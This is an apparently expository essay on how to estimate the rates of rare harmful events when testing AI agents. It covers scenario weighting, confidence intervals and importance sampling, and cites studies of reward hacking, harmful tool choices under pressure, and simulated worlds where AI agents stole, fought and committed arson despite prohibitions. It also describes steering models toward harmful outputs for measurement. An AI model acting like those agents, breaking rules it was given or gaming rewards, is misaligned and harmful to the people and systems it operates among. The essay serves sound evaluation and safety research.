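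Removing near-duplicates can badly distort the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model writes 900 routine weeks and 100 unusual ones. Because routine weeks resemble each other, a program that deletes near-duplicates might leave 30 of them and 90 of the unusual weeks. This raises the share of unusual weeks from 10% to 75% and discards the information about which situations were common. A filter for realism may have the opposite effect by deleting strange situations that do occur.

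The distortion is greatest when the generator searches for failures. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system for testing robots and other autonomous machines. A language model writes scenarios and a simulator runs them. When the results reveal an edge case, the model writes similar scenarios; otherwise it tries something new. This is a sensible way to find hazards, which is the system's purpose, but it can inflate the share of failures. If 100 initial scenarios contain one failure, and 30 of 50 variations on it also fail, the share rises from 1% to 21% although the machine under test is the same. A longer search could raise it further.

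Testers who know the real shares can correct for classes that appear too often, but they cannot reweight a class that never appears. Luong and Sanyal (2026), in *REGATTA*, looked for such gaps in scenarios for testing AI agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. Three language models wrote 180 test suites of 30 scenarios each. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, checked the suites against 125 legal and regulatory requirements, 25 for each of five combinations of industry and country. Each requirement had 36 relevant suites, with 1,080 scenarios in all. Even so, 22 of the requirements went untested in all 36 suites, and 60 (including those 22) were tested in fewer than a quarter of them.

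The suites regularly covered the core rules on money laundering and privacy but missed consumer disclosures, such as the annual percentage rate on a loan, and some financial ratios and administrative duties. More suites from the same generators would probably not have filled these gaps, since 36 separate attempts had not.

In their audit, Luong and Sanyal concluded that 24 of the checklist's 125 items misstated the rule in force. These errors may explain some of the gaps, because a scenario based on the correct rule need not match a misstated item. However, a financial expert reviewed 25 cases where the checking model had found no coverage and agreed with the model on all of them.

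A generated set of scenarios can also be less varied than its size suggests. The synthetic tasks in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a study of models trained to exploit loopholes, covered diverse subjects but had similar structures. Human reviewers found that 88% of the scenarios meant to contain a loophole reliably worked as intended, and 64% of those meant to contain none did. When a scenario doesn't work as intended, the analyst applies one situation's weight to results from another.

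Luong and Sanyal found a related problem when they planted weaknesses in an agent. Judging by the scenario texts, the suites from one generator should have exposed 67% of the weaknesses that manipulative users could exploit, but they exposed 20% when the agent ran the scenarios. The purchasing company should therefore check the logs of its outage runs to confirm that the register was down when an agent needed it.

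### Where the weights can come from

Replaying recorded use needs no separate weights, because common situations appear often in the recordings. However, the recordings must be detailed enough to rebuild each situation, and the recorded suppliers cannot react to anything the agents do differently. The recordings also contain few examples of rare situations. Two years of the company's records, about 100 working weeks, would contain roughly one outage.

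Software engineers have worked on the same problem. In 1993, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described the operational profile, a list of the operations users carry out and the probability of each. Testers select test cases according to those probabilities, so that the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use. Musa built the list in stages, from customer types to user types, system modes, functions and finally individual operations. For the purchasing company, the modes might be normal running, quarter-end and outage, and the functions might include reordering, adding a supplier and disputing an invoice.

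Building an operational profile requires sorting logs into classes, and sorting errors affect the weights in the same way that a grader's false alarms affect the event count. If a program wrongly labels 1% of routine weeks as outages, it will raise the apparent share of outages from 1% to about 2%, and the estimated event rate from 0.075% to about 0.10%.

The profile must also include the probabilities of combinations. Suppose supplier changes happen in one week in ten and outages in one week in a hundred. Multiplying the two shares gives one week in 1,000 with both. But if the IT department usually takes the register down to add suppliers, half of all outage weeks might include a supplier change, which is one week in 200. The company therefore has to count the weeks with both directly from its records. It classes them only as outage weeks so that it does not count them twice.

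With strata, the company needs only the real shares of three classes rather than a full profile, and it can still simulate as many weeks of each class as it likes. This is usually the best option for a company with some records but no detailed logs. The classes should separate situations with very different event rates, and the company has to be able to recognise them in its records. For example, it can identify weeks when the register was down for more than an hour, but not weeks when an agent feels under pressure.

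All of these methods assume that future use will resemble past use. But the company's records cover purchasing done by people. Staff may have put off adding new suppliers while the register was down, whereas agents might add them anyway. Few companies have yet deployed groups of connected agents outside coding, so most will have to start with records of human work and update the shares during the first months of deployment.

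If the company has no records, it can ask the people who know the work. They will probably answer more reliably if the question is about something they could have counted. "In how many weeks last year did the register go down?" is better than "What is the probability of an outage?" They also have to agree on what counts as an outage, since one may be thinking of ten-minute interruptions and another of lost days.

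The last option is to leave out the weights and report the event rate for each class, such as 3% per outage week. This requires no knowledge of the real mix, so it suits a developer whose agents will work for thousands of companies with different mixes. Each buyer can then supply its own frequency for each class. If a buyer has one outage week every two years, outage weeks add 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 expected events per year. In the buyer's risk model, the outage is the starting event, and 3% is the probability that the reported event follows.

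Most published results are best read as rates for the specific situations tested. The 46.9% from *PropensityBench* is the average rate of harmful choices when the safe tool keeps failing and the pressure keeps rising. A risk assessor can use it as a rough guide to that situation, once someone has estimated how often the situation arises.

### When the weights are guesses

Suppose the 90%, 9% and 1% shares came from the purchasing manager's memory and not from records. Whatever the true shares are, the weighted estimate must lie between 0% and 3%, the lowest and highest event rates of the three classes. That range is too wide to be much use, but the company can work out which guess matters most.

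The estimate rises by 0.03 percentage points for each percentage point of weeks that moves from the routine class to the outage class, but by only 0.005 for each point that moves from routine to supplier change. An error in the share of outages therefore changes the estimate six times as much as an equal error in the share of supplier changes, so the company should spend its time on estimating the share of outages.

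It can also calculate how wrong the guess would have to be to change a decision. If the managers will accept at most a 0.1% chance of the event per week, that limit corresponds to outages in about 1.8% of weeks, or roughly one a year. They then only need to know whether the register goes down more often than that, which the IT department can probably tell them.

If several experts disagree, the company should calculate the estimate separately for each one. Suppose three managers put the share of outage weeks at 0.5%, 1% and 5%, and all give the same figure for supplier changes. The estimates are 0.06%, 0.075% and 0.195%. Their average is 0.11%, but reporting only the average would hide that one estimate is well above the limit and the other two are below it. Before combining the answers, the company should find out whether the third manager knows about outages that the others missed.

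Even measured shares can be little better than guesses when a class is rare. If the company found one outage in 100 weeks of records, the true share could plausibly be from 0.03% to 5.4%, and the estimated event rate from 0.046% to 0.21%. Five outages in 500 weeks would narrow the range for the event rate to between 0.055% and 0.115%. But those records would go back ten years, and the older ones may well come from a different register with different faults.

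Even good records cannot establish each scenario's share of weeks if someone gains from changing it. A fraudster who can knock the register offline can choose the number of outage weeks. A company that takes this threat seriously should plan around the 3% rate for outage weeks and treat 0.075% as the rate when nobody interferes.

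## From counts of runs to an interval

The company's count of 8 events depends partly on chance, and an interval gives the range of rates that could plausibly have produced it.

The usual interval for benchmark scores is the observed frequency plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a frequency p from N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for evaluations with many questions. For 8 events in 1,000 runs, the interval is 0.25% to 1.35%, and both limits are too low because the normal approximation is poor when events are few. With zero events, the standard error is also zero, so the interval contains only 0%, as if the rate were known exactly.

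### Eight events in 1,000 runs

The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works for any count. Its upper limit is the rate at which 1,000 runs would produce 8 or fewer events only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which they would produce 8 or more only 2.5% of the time. For k events in N runs, a spreadsheet gives both limits:

lower limit = BETA.INV(0.025, k, N − k + 1)

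upper limit = BETA.INV(0.975, k + 1, N − k)

With 8 events in 1,000 runs, the interval is about 0.35% to 1.6%. The true rate in the simulator could therefore be less than half the observed 0.8%, or about double it. If the runs are independent, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution of the rates that were plausible before the test. The results then update it. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that works like adding half an event and half an uneventful run to the data. With this prior, the limits are BETA.INV(0.025, k + 0.5, N − k + 0.5) and the same expression with 0.975, which gives 0.38% to 1.5% for the company. Given the prior, the rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

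The two intervals are almost the same here, so the choice depends on how the company will use the result. The Jeffreys method gives a whole distribution, which is convenient for a risk model that draws random values for its inputs. The exact interval is safer for a limit that someone will rely on, especially when the count is zero and the prior has a large influence on the Jeffreys interval.

### Zero events in 400 runs

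None of the 400 routine weeks produced an event. If the event rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of N runs without an event is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 400 runs the limit is 0.75%. The Jeffreys prior would give 0.48%, and the difference comes entirely from the prior. The approximation is good above about 30 runs, but for 5 runs it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

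A few clean runs are therefore very weak evidence. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small model 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With 5 tries per prompt, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe response, but 790 of those produced at least one in a separate test with 150 tries each. The overall rate of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 7.50% in the first test to 7.54% in the second. Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate the average over thousands of prompts, but not to show that any single prompt was safe.

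The zero count matters for the purchasing company because routine weeks are so common. The table gives the one-sided 95% limit for each class of week and how much that class would add to the weekly rate at that limit.

| Class of week | Events | Upper limit on event rate | Share of real weeks | Contribution at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 of 400 | 0.75% | 90% | 0.68 percentage points |
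| Supplier change | 2 of 400 | 1.6% | 9% | 0.14 percentage points |
| Outage | 6 of 200 | 5.8% | 1% | 0.06 percentage points |

The weighted estimate was 0.075%, with nothing from routine weeks. Those weeks alone could add as much as 0.68 percentage points, nine times the whole estimate. Adding up the last column would overstate the risk, because all three classes are unlikely to be at their upper limits together, but routine weeks are clearly the main source of uncertainty. Further runs should go mainly to those weeks, even though they have produced no events and the outage weeks have produced six.

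If the managers will accept at most 0.1% a week, and the other two classes contribute 0.075%, routine weeks can contribute at most 0.025 percentage points. The event rate in routine weeks must then be below 0.028%. By the rule of three, the company would need about 10,800 routine weeks without an event to show that.

Neyman allocation, a standard way of dividing runs between classes, could lead the company to do the opposite. It gives each class runs in proportion to its share of real weeks multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. Routine weeks had no events, so their outcomes appear not to vary and they would get no further runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) bases the allocation on a small pilot test and a Bayesian model, in which no task's estimated rate is exactly zero. If the company uses its Jeffreys estimates in the same way, almost four-fifths of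 further runs go to routine weeks.

### Why 1,000 runs may be worth only 208

All these intervals assume that the 1,000 runs were independent trials. But the company ran each of its 50 scenarios 20 times, and the runs of one scenario share suppliers, deadlines and faults. If one run ends in a bad payment, the other 19 are more likely to end in one too.

The correlation between runs of the same scenario, r, measures this. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. If every scenario has the same event rate, r is 0. If all runs of a scenario always end the same way, r is 1. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the overall frequency is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

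design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With 20 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The company's 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 208 independent runs (1,000/4.8). The interval around 0.8% widens from 0.35%–1.6% to roughly 0.07%–3.2%.

The 0.2 is an assumption, and the company should estimate r from its own results. If one scenario had an event rate of 40% and the other 49 had none, r would be about 0.4 and the 1,000 runs would count as about 120 independent runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and question difficulty. Those figures are for correct answers, and correlations for rare harms could be quite different. The paper gives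 a simpler formula for error bars that divides by the total number of runs, as if r were zero. The company should not use it, because it would make the interval too narrow.

The effect can be large in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller analysed one reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. On another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

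Repeating the same scenarios soon adds little information. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) splits the variance of an average success rate into chance within each task and differences between tasks. More runs of the same tasks reduce only the first part. With r = 0.2, the company's 50 scenarios can be equivalent to at most 50/0.2 = 250 independent runs, however often they are repeated. The company already has the equivalent of 208, and running each scenario 2,000 times would raise that only to about 250. A thousand different scenarios, run once each, would be equivalent to 1,000 independent runs.

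For a fixed total number of runs, it is therefore better to have many scenarios with few runs each. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Some repetition is still useful, because the company cannot estimate r from one run per scenario.

This matters because the company wants to know the event rate in real weeks, and its 50 scenarios are a small sample. It wouldn't matter if the company only wanted the rate under those 50 scenarios. In a 2026 report on evaluation statistics, the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent.

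The estimate for routine weeks also looks less certain, because its 400 runs came from only 20 scenarios. If r is 0.2 there as well, those runs carry about as much information as 83 independent runs, the upper limit on the event rate rises from 0.75% to 3.5%, and routine weeks could add 3.2 percentage points to the weekly rate. The company can't estimate r from these runs because none of them produced an event, so it should write new routine scenarios instead of running the same 20 again.

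### Resampling scenarios and hierarchical models

The cluster bootstrap allows for the correlation without calculating r, by resampling whole scenarios. A program draws scenarios at random from the original set, with replacement, until it has as many as before. Some scenarios may be drawn more than once and others not at all, and the program includes all 20 runs each time it draws a scenario. It then recalculates the weighted rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The company should draw separately within each class of week, so that every resample has 20 routine, 20 supplier-change and 10 outage scenarios.

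Resampling works well with many scenarios but badly with ten. Suppose three of the outage scenarios had two events each and the other seven had none. The resampled event rate for outage weeks then runs from 0% to 6%. The lower limit must be wrong, since the event did occur. For routine weeks, every resample gives zero because the data contain no events, so the company still needs the rule of three for that class.

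A hierarchical model handles small numbers better. It assumes that the scenarios' event rates come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. One common version, the beta-binomial model, pulls each scenario's estimate towards the average as if the scenario had (1 − r)/r extra runs at the average rate. If r = 0.2, that is 4 extra runs. With an average of 3% for outage weeks, a scenario with 2 events in 20 runs then gets an estimate of 8.8% instead of 10%, and one with no events in 20 runs gets 0.5% instead of zero.

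*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that such a model can also use prior knowledge to stabilize estimates for tasks with little data. NIST tested a related model on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages did. The gain depends on the model being well specified. With only 8 events, the company could not check whether its scenarios' event rates follow a beta distribution, and the upper limit may depend heavily on that assumption. The company should try at least one other distribution and report the results from each.

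### Hundreds of crimes in five worlds

Long simulations of whole populations can produce hundreds of events in a single run. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten AI agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could talk, vote, publish and trade the credits they needed to stay alive. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. The researchers set up five of these worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models.

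The researchers' company also published its own account, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which gives these totals:

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

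Other counts have been published. The news site Verdict reported 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts in the Gemini world, a total of 618 that presumably excludes thefts. The company's own two publications also differ. The paper by Akkil and colleagues counts 237 crimes in the mixed world, and neither publication explains the gap. The paper also reports the raw output of a language model that classified every action, with 600 violations in the mixed world and 1,018 in the Gemini world. That model also flagged lies, failed attempts and agents' notes about earlier crimes.

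Even a perfect count would not give a reliable rate. The Gemini world's 683 crimes in 150 agent-days come to 4.6 per agent-day. The 95% interval would be 4.2 to 4.9 if the crimes were independent, but one crime often led to another. In the Grok world, one agent punched another, which hit back within the same minute, and the fighting soon spread to theft and threats. An interval that assumes independent crimes does not measure how much a second Gemini world would differ from the first.

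The behaviour of one or two agents can also determine the total. In the mixed world, two agents running on Gemini, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes the paper reports, while a third Gemini agent committed 3. If Flora and Mira had behaved like the third, the total would have been about 27.

The independent unit here is the world, and the published results contain only one world per condition. One world is enough to show that a population of agents can commit hundreds of prohibited acts under these rules, but not to estimate how likely that is or how much the outcome varies between worlds. The Claude world, which had no crimes, is even weaker evidence. With N = 1, the equation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95%, so this result is compatible with crimes in up to 95% of such worlds.

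Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say that the overall outcome was consistent, though the numbers varied. This makes it more likely that the large differences between the models are real. But they published only one representative run per configuration and did not report the number of runs or the spread. Five clean Claude worlds would lower the upper limit from 95% to 45%, and ten would lower it to 26%. The researchers make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

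Smaller differences deserve more caution. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but 0.4% in the mixed world. The paper suggests this may be because the majority around them behaved better. The Claude agents went from no violations to three, all by one agent in a single episode after Flora had twice burned down its home. Each comparison uses just one world of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of the other agents from chance.

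In September 2026 the company released a second edition, in which the agents also faced phishing attacks and false information. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports seven worlds, while Inc. Russia describes eight, one for each of seven models and a mixed one. The Grok world again ended on the fourth day, which is some evidence that the first collapse was not a fluke, although the model was a newer version. Five worlds with the same model would have been more useful for estimating a rate than five worlds with different ones.

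The purchasing company's design avoids part of this problem. It counts each week at most once, so a chain of linked payments cannot inflate the total. Each simulated week also starts fresh, so the company has 1,000 short histories, compared with the five long ones Emergence AI published.

### How many runs direct sampling needs

Direct sampling means running the simulation many times unchanged and counting the events. The number of runs it needs follows from the standard error. Dividing √(p(1 − p)/N) by p gives the relative error, which is close to 1/√(pN) when p is small. For a relative error ε, the number of independent runs is therefore

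N ≈ 1/(p × ε²)

Since pN is the expected number of events, the relative standard error depends almost entirely on how many events occur. The company's 8 events give a relative standard error of 1/√8, or 35%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 events, which means 12,500 runs at an event rate of 0.8%, 133,000 at 0.075%, and ten million at one in 100,000. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% needs almost four times as many runs, and correlation between runs multiplies the number by the design effect.

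The formula requires p, which the company is trying to estimate. In practice, the company can keep running simulations until it has seen enough events. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduces a program that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. For rare events, the precision target has to be relative to the event rate. A rule that stopped when the interval was less than one percentage point wide would have stopped after 400 routine weeks without an event, when the upper limit was still ten times the company's whole weekly estimate.

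If a simulated week with 40 agents cost $20, the 133,000 weeks would cost about $2.7 million, which is a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer runs.

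## Importance sampling of scenarios and of agent actions

Importance sampling can require far fewer runs than direct sampling. Testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur, then give those results less weight to compensate. The purchasing company used a simple version of this when it put outages in 20% of its runs but counted them as 1% of real weeks. Testers can also make an agent's model more likely to misbehave, then weight its outputs to compensate.

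### Why the weights give the right answer

Let x be a complete run, meaning the scenario and everything that follows. Write p(x) for its probability under the target distribution and q(x) for its probability under the sampling distribution, and let I(x) be 1 if the event occurs in the run and 0 if it doesn't. The rate that the company wants is the total probability of all runs with an event:

μ = Σ p(x) × I(x)

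Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, w(x), so the right-hand side is the average of w(x) × I(x) over runs drawn from q. To estimate it, the testers draw N runs from q, add up the weights of those in which the event occurred, and divide by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches μ, as long as q gives some chance to every run that contains the event and could occur in deployment. If the testers never simulate a week with two outages, for example, reweighting can't account for events in such weeks.

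If the testers change only the mix of scenarios, the agents behave the same way under p and q once a scenario has started. Their action probabilities therefore cancel, and the weight is the scenario's real-world share divided by its share of the runs.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Let s be the share of sampled runs in which the event occurs, and let c be the standard deviation of the weights among those runs, divided by their mean. The square of the relative standard error is then

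(1/N) × [(1 − s)/s + c²/s]

The first part shrinks as the event becomes more common in the sample, and the second shrinks as the weights of the event runs become more equal. In direct sampling every weight is 1, so only the first part remains. A perfect sampling distribution would produce only event runs, in their real proportions. Both parts would then be zero and a single run would give μ exactly, but building that distribution requires already knowing μ.

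### A second route to the same event

Suppose another company has a more reliable supplier register, which is down in only 0.1% of weeks. An outage leads to the event 10% of the time. If we assume for now that nothing else causes the event, its true weekly rate is 0.0001.

In 10,000 runs of direct sampling, the testers can expect ten outage weeks and one event, with a 37% chance of seeing no event. If they put an outage in half of the runs instead, they can expect 500 events. Each event has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0001. The relative standard error is about 4%, which direct sampling would need more than five million runs to match.

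Now suppose the event also occurs in ordinary weeks with probability 0.0002, perhaps because an agent occasionally confuses two suppliers with similar names. The true rate becomes 0.0003, and two-thirds of it comes from ordinary weeks. The testers' 10,000 runs include 5,000 ordinary weeks, in which they would see one event on average but have a 37% chance of seeing none. If they see none, they would report 0.0001, a third of the true rate, with a 95% interval of about 0.00009 to 0.00011.

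The estimate is still unbiased. When one event occurs in an ordinary week, its weight is about 2 and the estimate is correct, at 0.0003. Two such events give 0.0005, and three give 0.0007. These high estimates balance the low ones over many repetitions, but the company does the exercise only once.

The table shows what happens with 10,000 runs as the testers simulate more outages.

| Share of runs with an outage | Expected events in outage weeks | Expected events in ordinary weeks | Chance of seeing no event in ordinary weeks | Relative error the testers would then calculate | True relative error |
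|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (direct sampling) | 1 | 2 | 14% | about 100% | 58% |
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 37% | 4% | 67% |
| 99% | 990 | 0.02 | 98% | 3% | 470% |

When the event can happen by two routes, simulating outages in half the runs is slightly worse than direct sampling. Simulating them in 99% of runs is far worse, yet its estimate would usually look the most precise of the three.

### Why effective sample size gives no warning

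Analysts often check the weights by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the others. A low value means that a few runs dominate the estimate.

When the testers see no event in ordinary weeks, all 500 event runs have the same weight, 0.002, so their effective sample size is 500, the highest possible. A single event in an ordinary week would cut it to about 2, so the figure drops only after the missing route has appeared. Calculating it over all 10,000 runs doesn't help, because the result doesn't depend on which runs contained the event and is about 5,000 whether or not the second route exists. Yang and colleagues likewise caution that unobserved routes can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the measured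 effective sample size stays high.

Keeping a good share of ordinary runs in the sample is safer because it limits the weights. If half of the runs come from the target distribution, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of direct sampling. If outages occur in 99% of runs, however, an event in an ordinary week has a weight of 100.

The testers should also set an upper limit on the event rate in ordinary weeks. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary weeks without an event are compatible with a rate of up to 0.0006. Adding the 0.0001 from outages gives an upper limit of about 0.0007, which is much higher than 0.00011 but includes the true rate.

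Large weights also magnify the effect of the grader's mistakes. One false alarm in an ordinary week would add 0.0002 to the estimate, as much as 1,000 false alarms in outage weeks. A person should read every flagged run that has a large weight.

### The target distribution has to be known

Every weight has a real-world probability in its numerator, so any error in that probability carries over into the estimate. If outages occur in 0.1% of weeks, there is about one every twenty years, so the second company can hardly have measured the figure from its own records. If the true share is 0.2%, outages contribute twice as much as the company calculated, and the 4% relative error does not include this possible error.

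Nobody can calculate importance weights for scenarios that a language model wrote freely, because their probability under the target distribution, and usually under the sampling distribution too, is unknown.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by having an ordinary program draw the facts of each scenario, such as whether the register is down and for how long, from stated probabilities. The language model then only writes up those facts as emails, invoices and so on. If the probability of each wording given the facts doesn't depend on how often those facts are sampled, it cancels from the weight. Testers then need real-world probabilities only for the facts, and they may be able to estimate these from records.

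Researchers who tested driverless cars had such records, but few purchasing departments have anything comparable. In the mid-2010s, Ding Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to recorded lane changes by human drivers, then simulated the dangerous ones more often and weighted the resulting crashes. In 2018, Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues applied the same idea to highway traffic.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests another distribution, the one defined by a red team's procedure for producing inputs. One can then ask how likely that procedure is to find a failure, even if the team has never found one. This probability is well defined and could be useful for comparing models but, like other red-team results, it does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

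### Rare outputs from random inputs

Much of the recent work on language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton avoided the problem of an unknown target distribution by defining the input distributions themselves. One consisted of random hexadecimal digits, and another of English words drawn independently according to how common they are. They estimated how often a small model, given such an input, would output a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The model always produced its most probable token, so all the randomness was in the input.

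The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton established them by running the models on more than four billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls. One of their importance samplers identified which input tokens tended to favour the target and drew those more often. The other moved through possible inputs by changing one token at a time. Both did better than direct sampling and than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

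Wu and Hilton's importance samplers have to find inputs that produce the rare output, which can be extremely hard. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods and found that both importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Such a zero means only that the search failed. The purchasing company could get one too if it sampled outages heavily but the payments it worries about had another cause.

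### Making the agent more likely to misbehave

Agents choose their words partly at random, so some failures are rare even within a single scenario. Changing the mix of scenarios doesn't make these failures more common within each one, so testers can instead sample from an altered version of the model.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight of an output from the altered model is therefore

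w = Π [probability of the token in the original model / probability of the token in the altered model]

with one factor for each token in the output. Suppose the original model starts its reply about an unverified supplier with "Approved" once in 1,000 times, and the altered model does so once in 5. That token contributes a factor of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. If the two models agree on all later tokens, the output counts as 0.005 of an event.

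Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models by activation steering. They recorded a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of that difference to its activity while it generated text. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the queries and used them for all queries.

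In tests of five models on 313 harmful requests, importance sampling generally produced estimates that matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. Many of the requests had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

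The agreement is hard to judge for the rarest outputs. The reference figures came from 10,000 direct samples, in which an output with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling had produced no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

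Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) got worse results with the same steering method when they compared it with their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. For Llama-3.1-8B, the steering estimates were on average 31% too low for disinformation requests, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods, over five repetitions of 1,024 samples. But in the first two categories, the steered model gave harmful answers less often than the original, so they had probably tuned it badly. The comparison still suggests that action-level sampling is easy to get wrong. Their own method copies promising partial outputs and does not alter the model, so it belongs with splitting.

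Liu and colleagues also measured the error that results when the sampling distribution misses some routes to the event. They tuned the steering method to estimate how often a small story-writing model would produce highly toxic text, and the estimate was within about 3% of the reference figure. They then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The true probability rose to 0.00029, but the estimate was 0.00012, which is 58% too low, because the altered model had rarely written the milder toxic stories that now counted. A company that broadens its definition of the event, for example to include split payments, should therefore check whether its old samples cover the new cases, and will usually need new samples.

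A precise estimate for one prompt can also be far off for a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at drawing out harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Testers therefore still need a realistic mix of scenarios. They can bias the sampling of both scenarios and actions if they multiply the two importance weights.

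### Training the altered model

Activation steering requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be unavailable if the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the altered model without such examples. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The current altered model writes a batch of 128 outputs.
2. A training step pushes the model towards a stand-in score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is the appearance of a certain word, for example, the score is based on the word's probability at each step.
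3. A penalty in the same training step pulls the model back towards the original at every token, so that it doesn't settle on one odd way of producing the event.
4. The program strengthens the penalty if the effective sample size is too low and weakens it if it is too high.

After 300 cycles, the testers freeze the model, draw fresh outputs and weight them as usual.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a given token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose these because their true probabilities can be calculated accurately from the model's token probabilities, even if the token never appears.

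For single-token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the smaller model needed about 1,100 samples of 50 tokens to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Even with training included, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling.

The gain was much smaller for more complicated events. For the rarest event that required three words in a fixed order, with a probability of about one in 800,000, the method was 35 times as efficient as direct sampling. For the rarest that required three words in any order, it was 11 times as efficient. The most common three-word event in a fixed order occurred about once in 390 outputs, and there the method needed almost 60 times as much computation as direct sampling because of the training.

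The first purchasing company's event is probably too common for this method to be worthwhile. If the weighted estimate of 0.075% a week is right, about 4,000 direct runs would be enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten, whereas the training alone used 38,400 outputs. The method would make more sense for an event that occurs once in a million weeks.

The company would also have to invent a good stand-in score. Yang and colleagues argue that the score must be high for every important route to the event, but may be high for harmless runs too. Missing a route can ruin the estimate, whereas false positives only waste samples. For the purchasing company, the probability that an agent orders any payment above $10,000 would be a reasonable choice, even though most such payments are legitimate. The probability that an agent marks a supplier as verified would be a bad choice, because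 it misses agents that pay without using the register.

### Long runs and many agents

These tests used single replies or short texts. A simulated week with 40 agents involves thousands of decisions, and a run's weight is the product of the weights of all those decisions.

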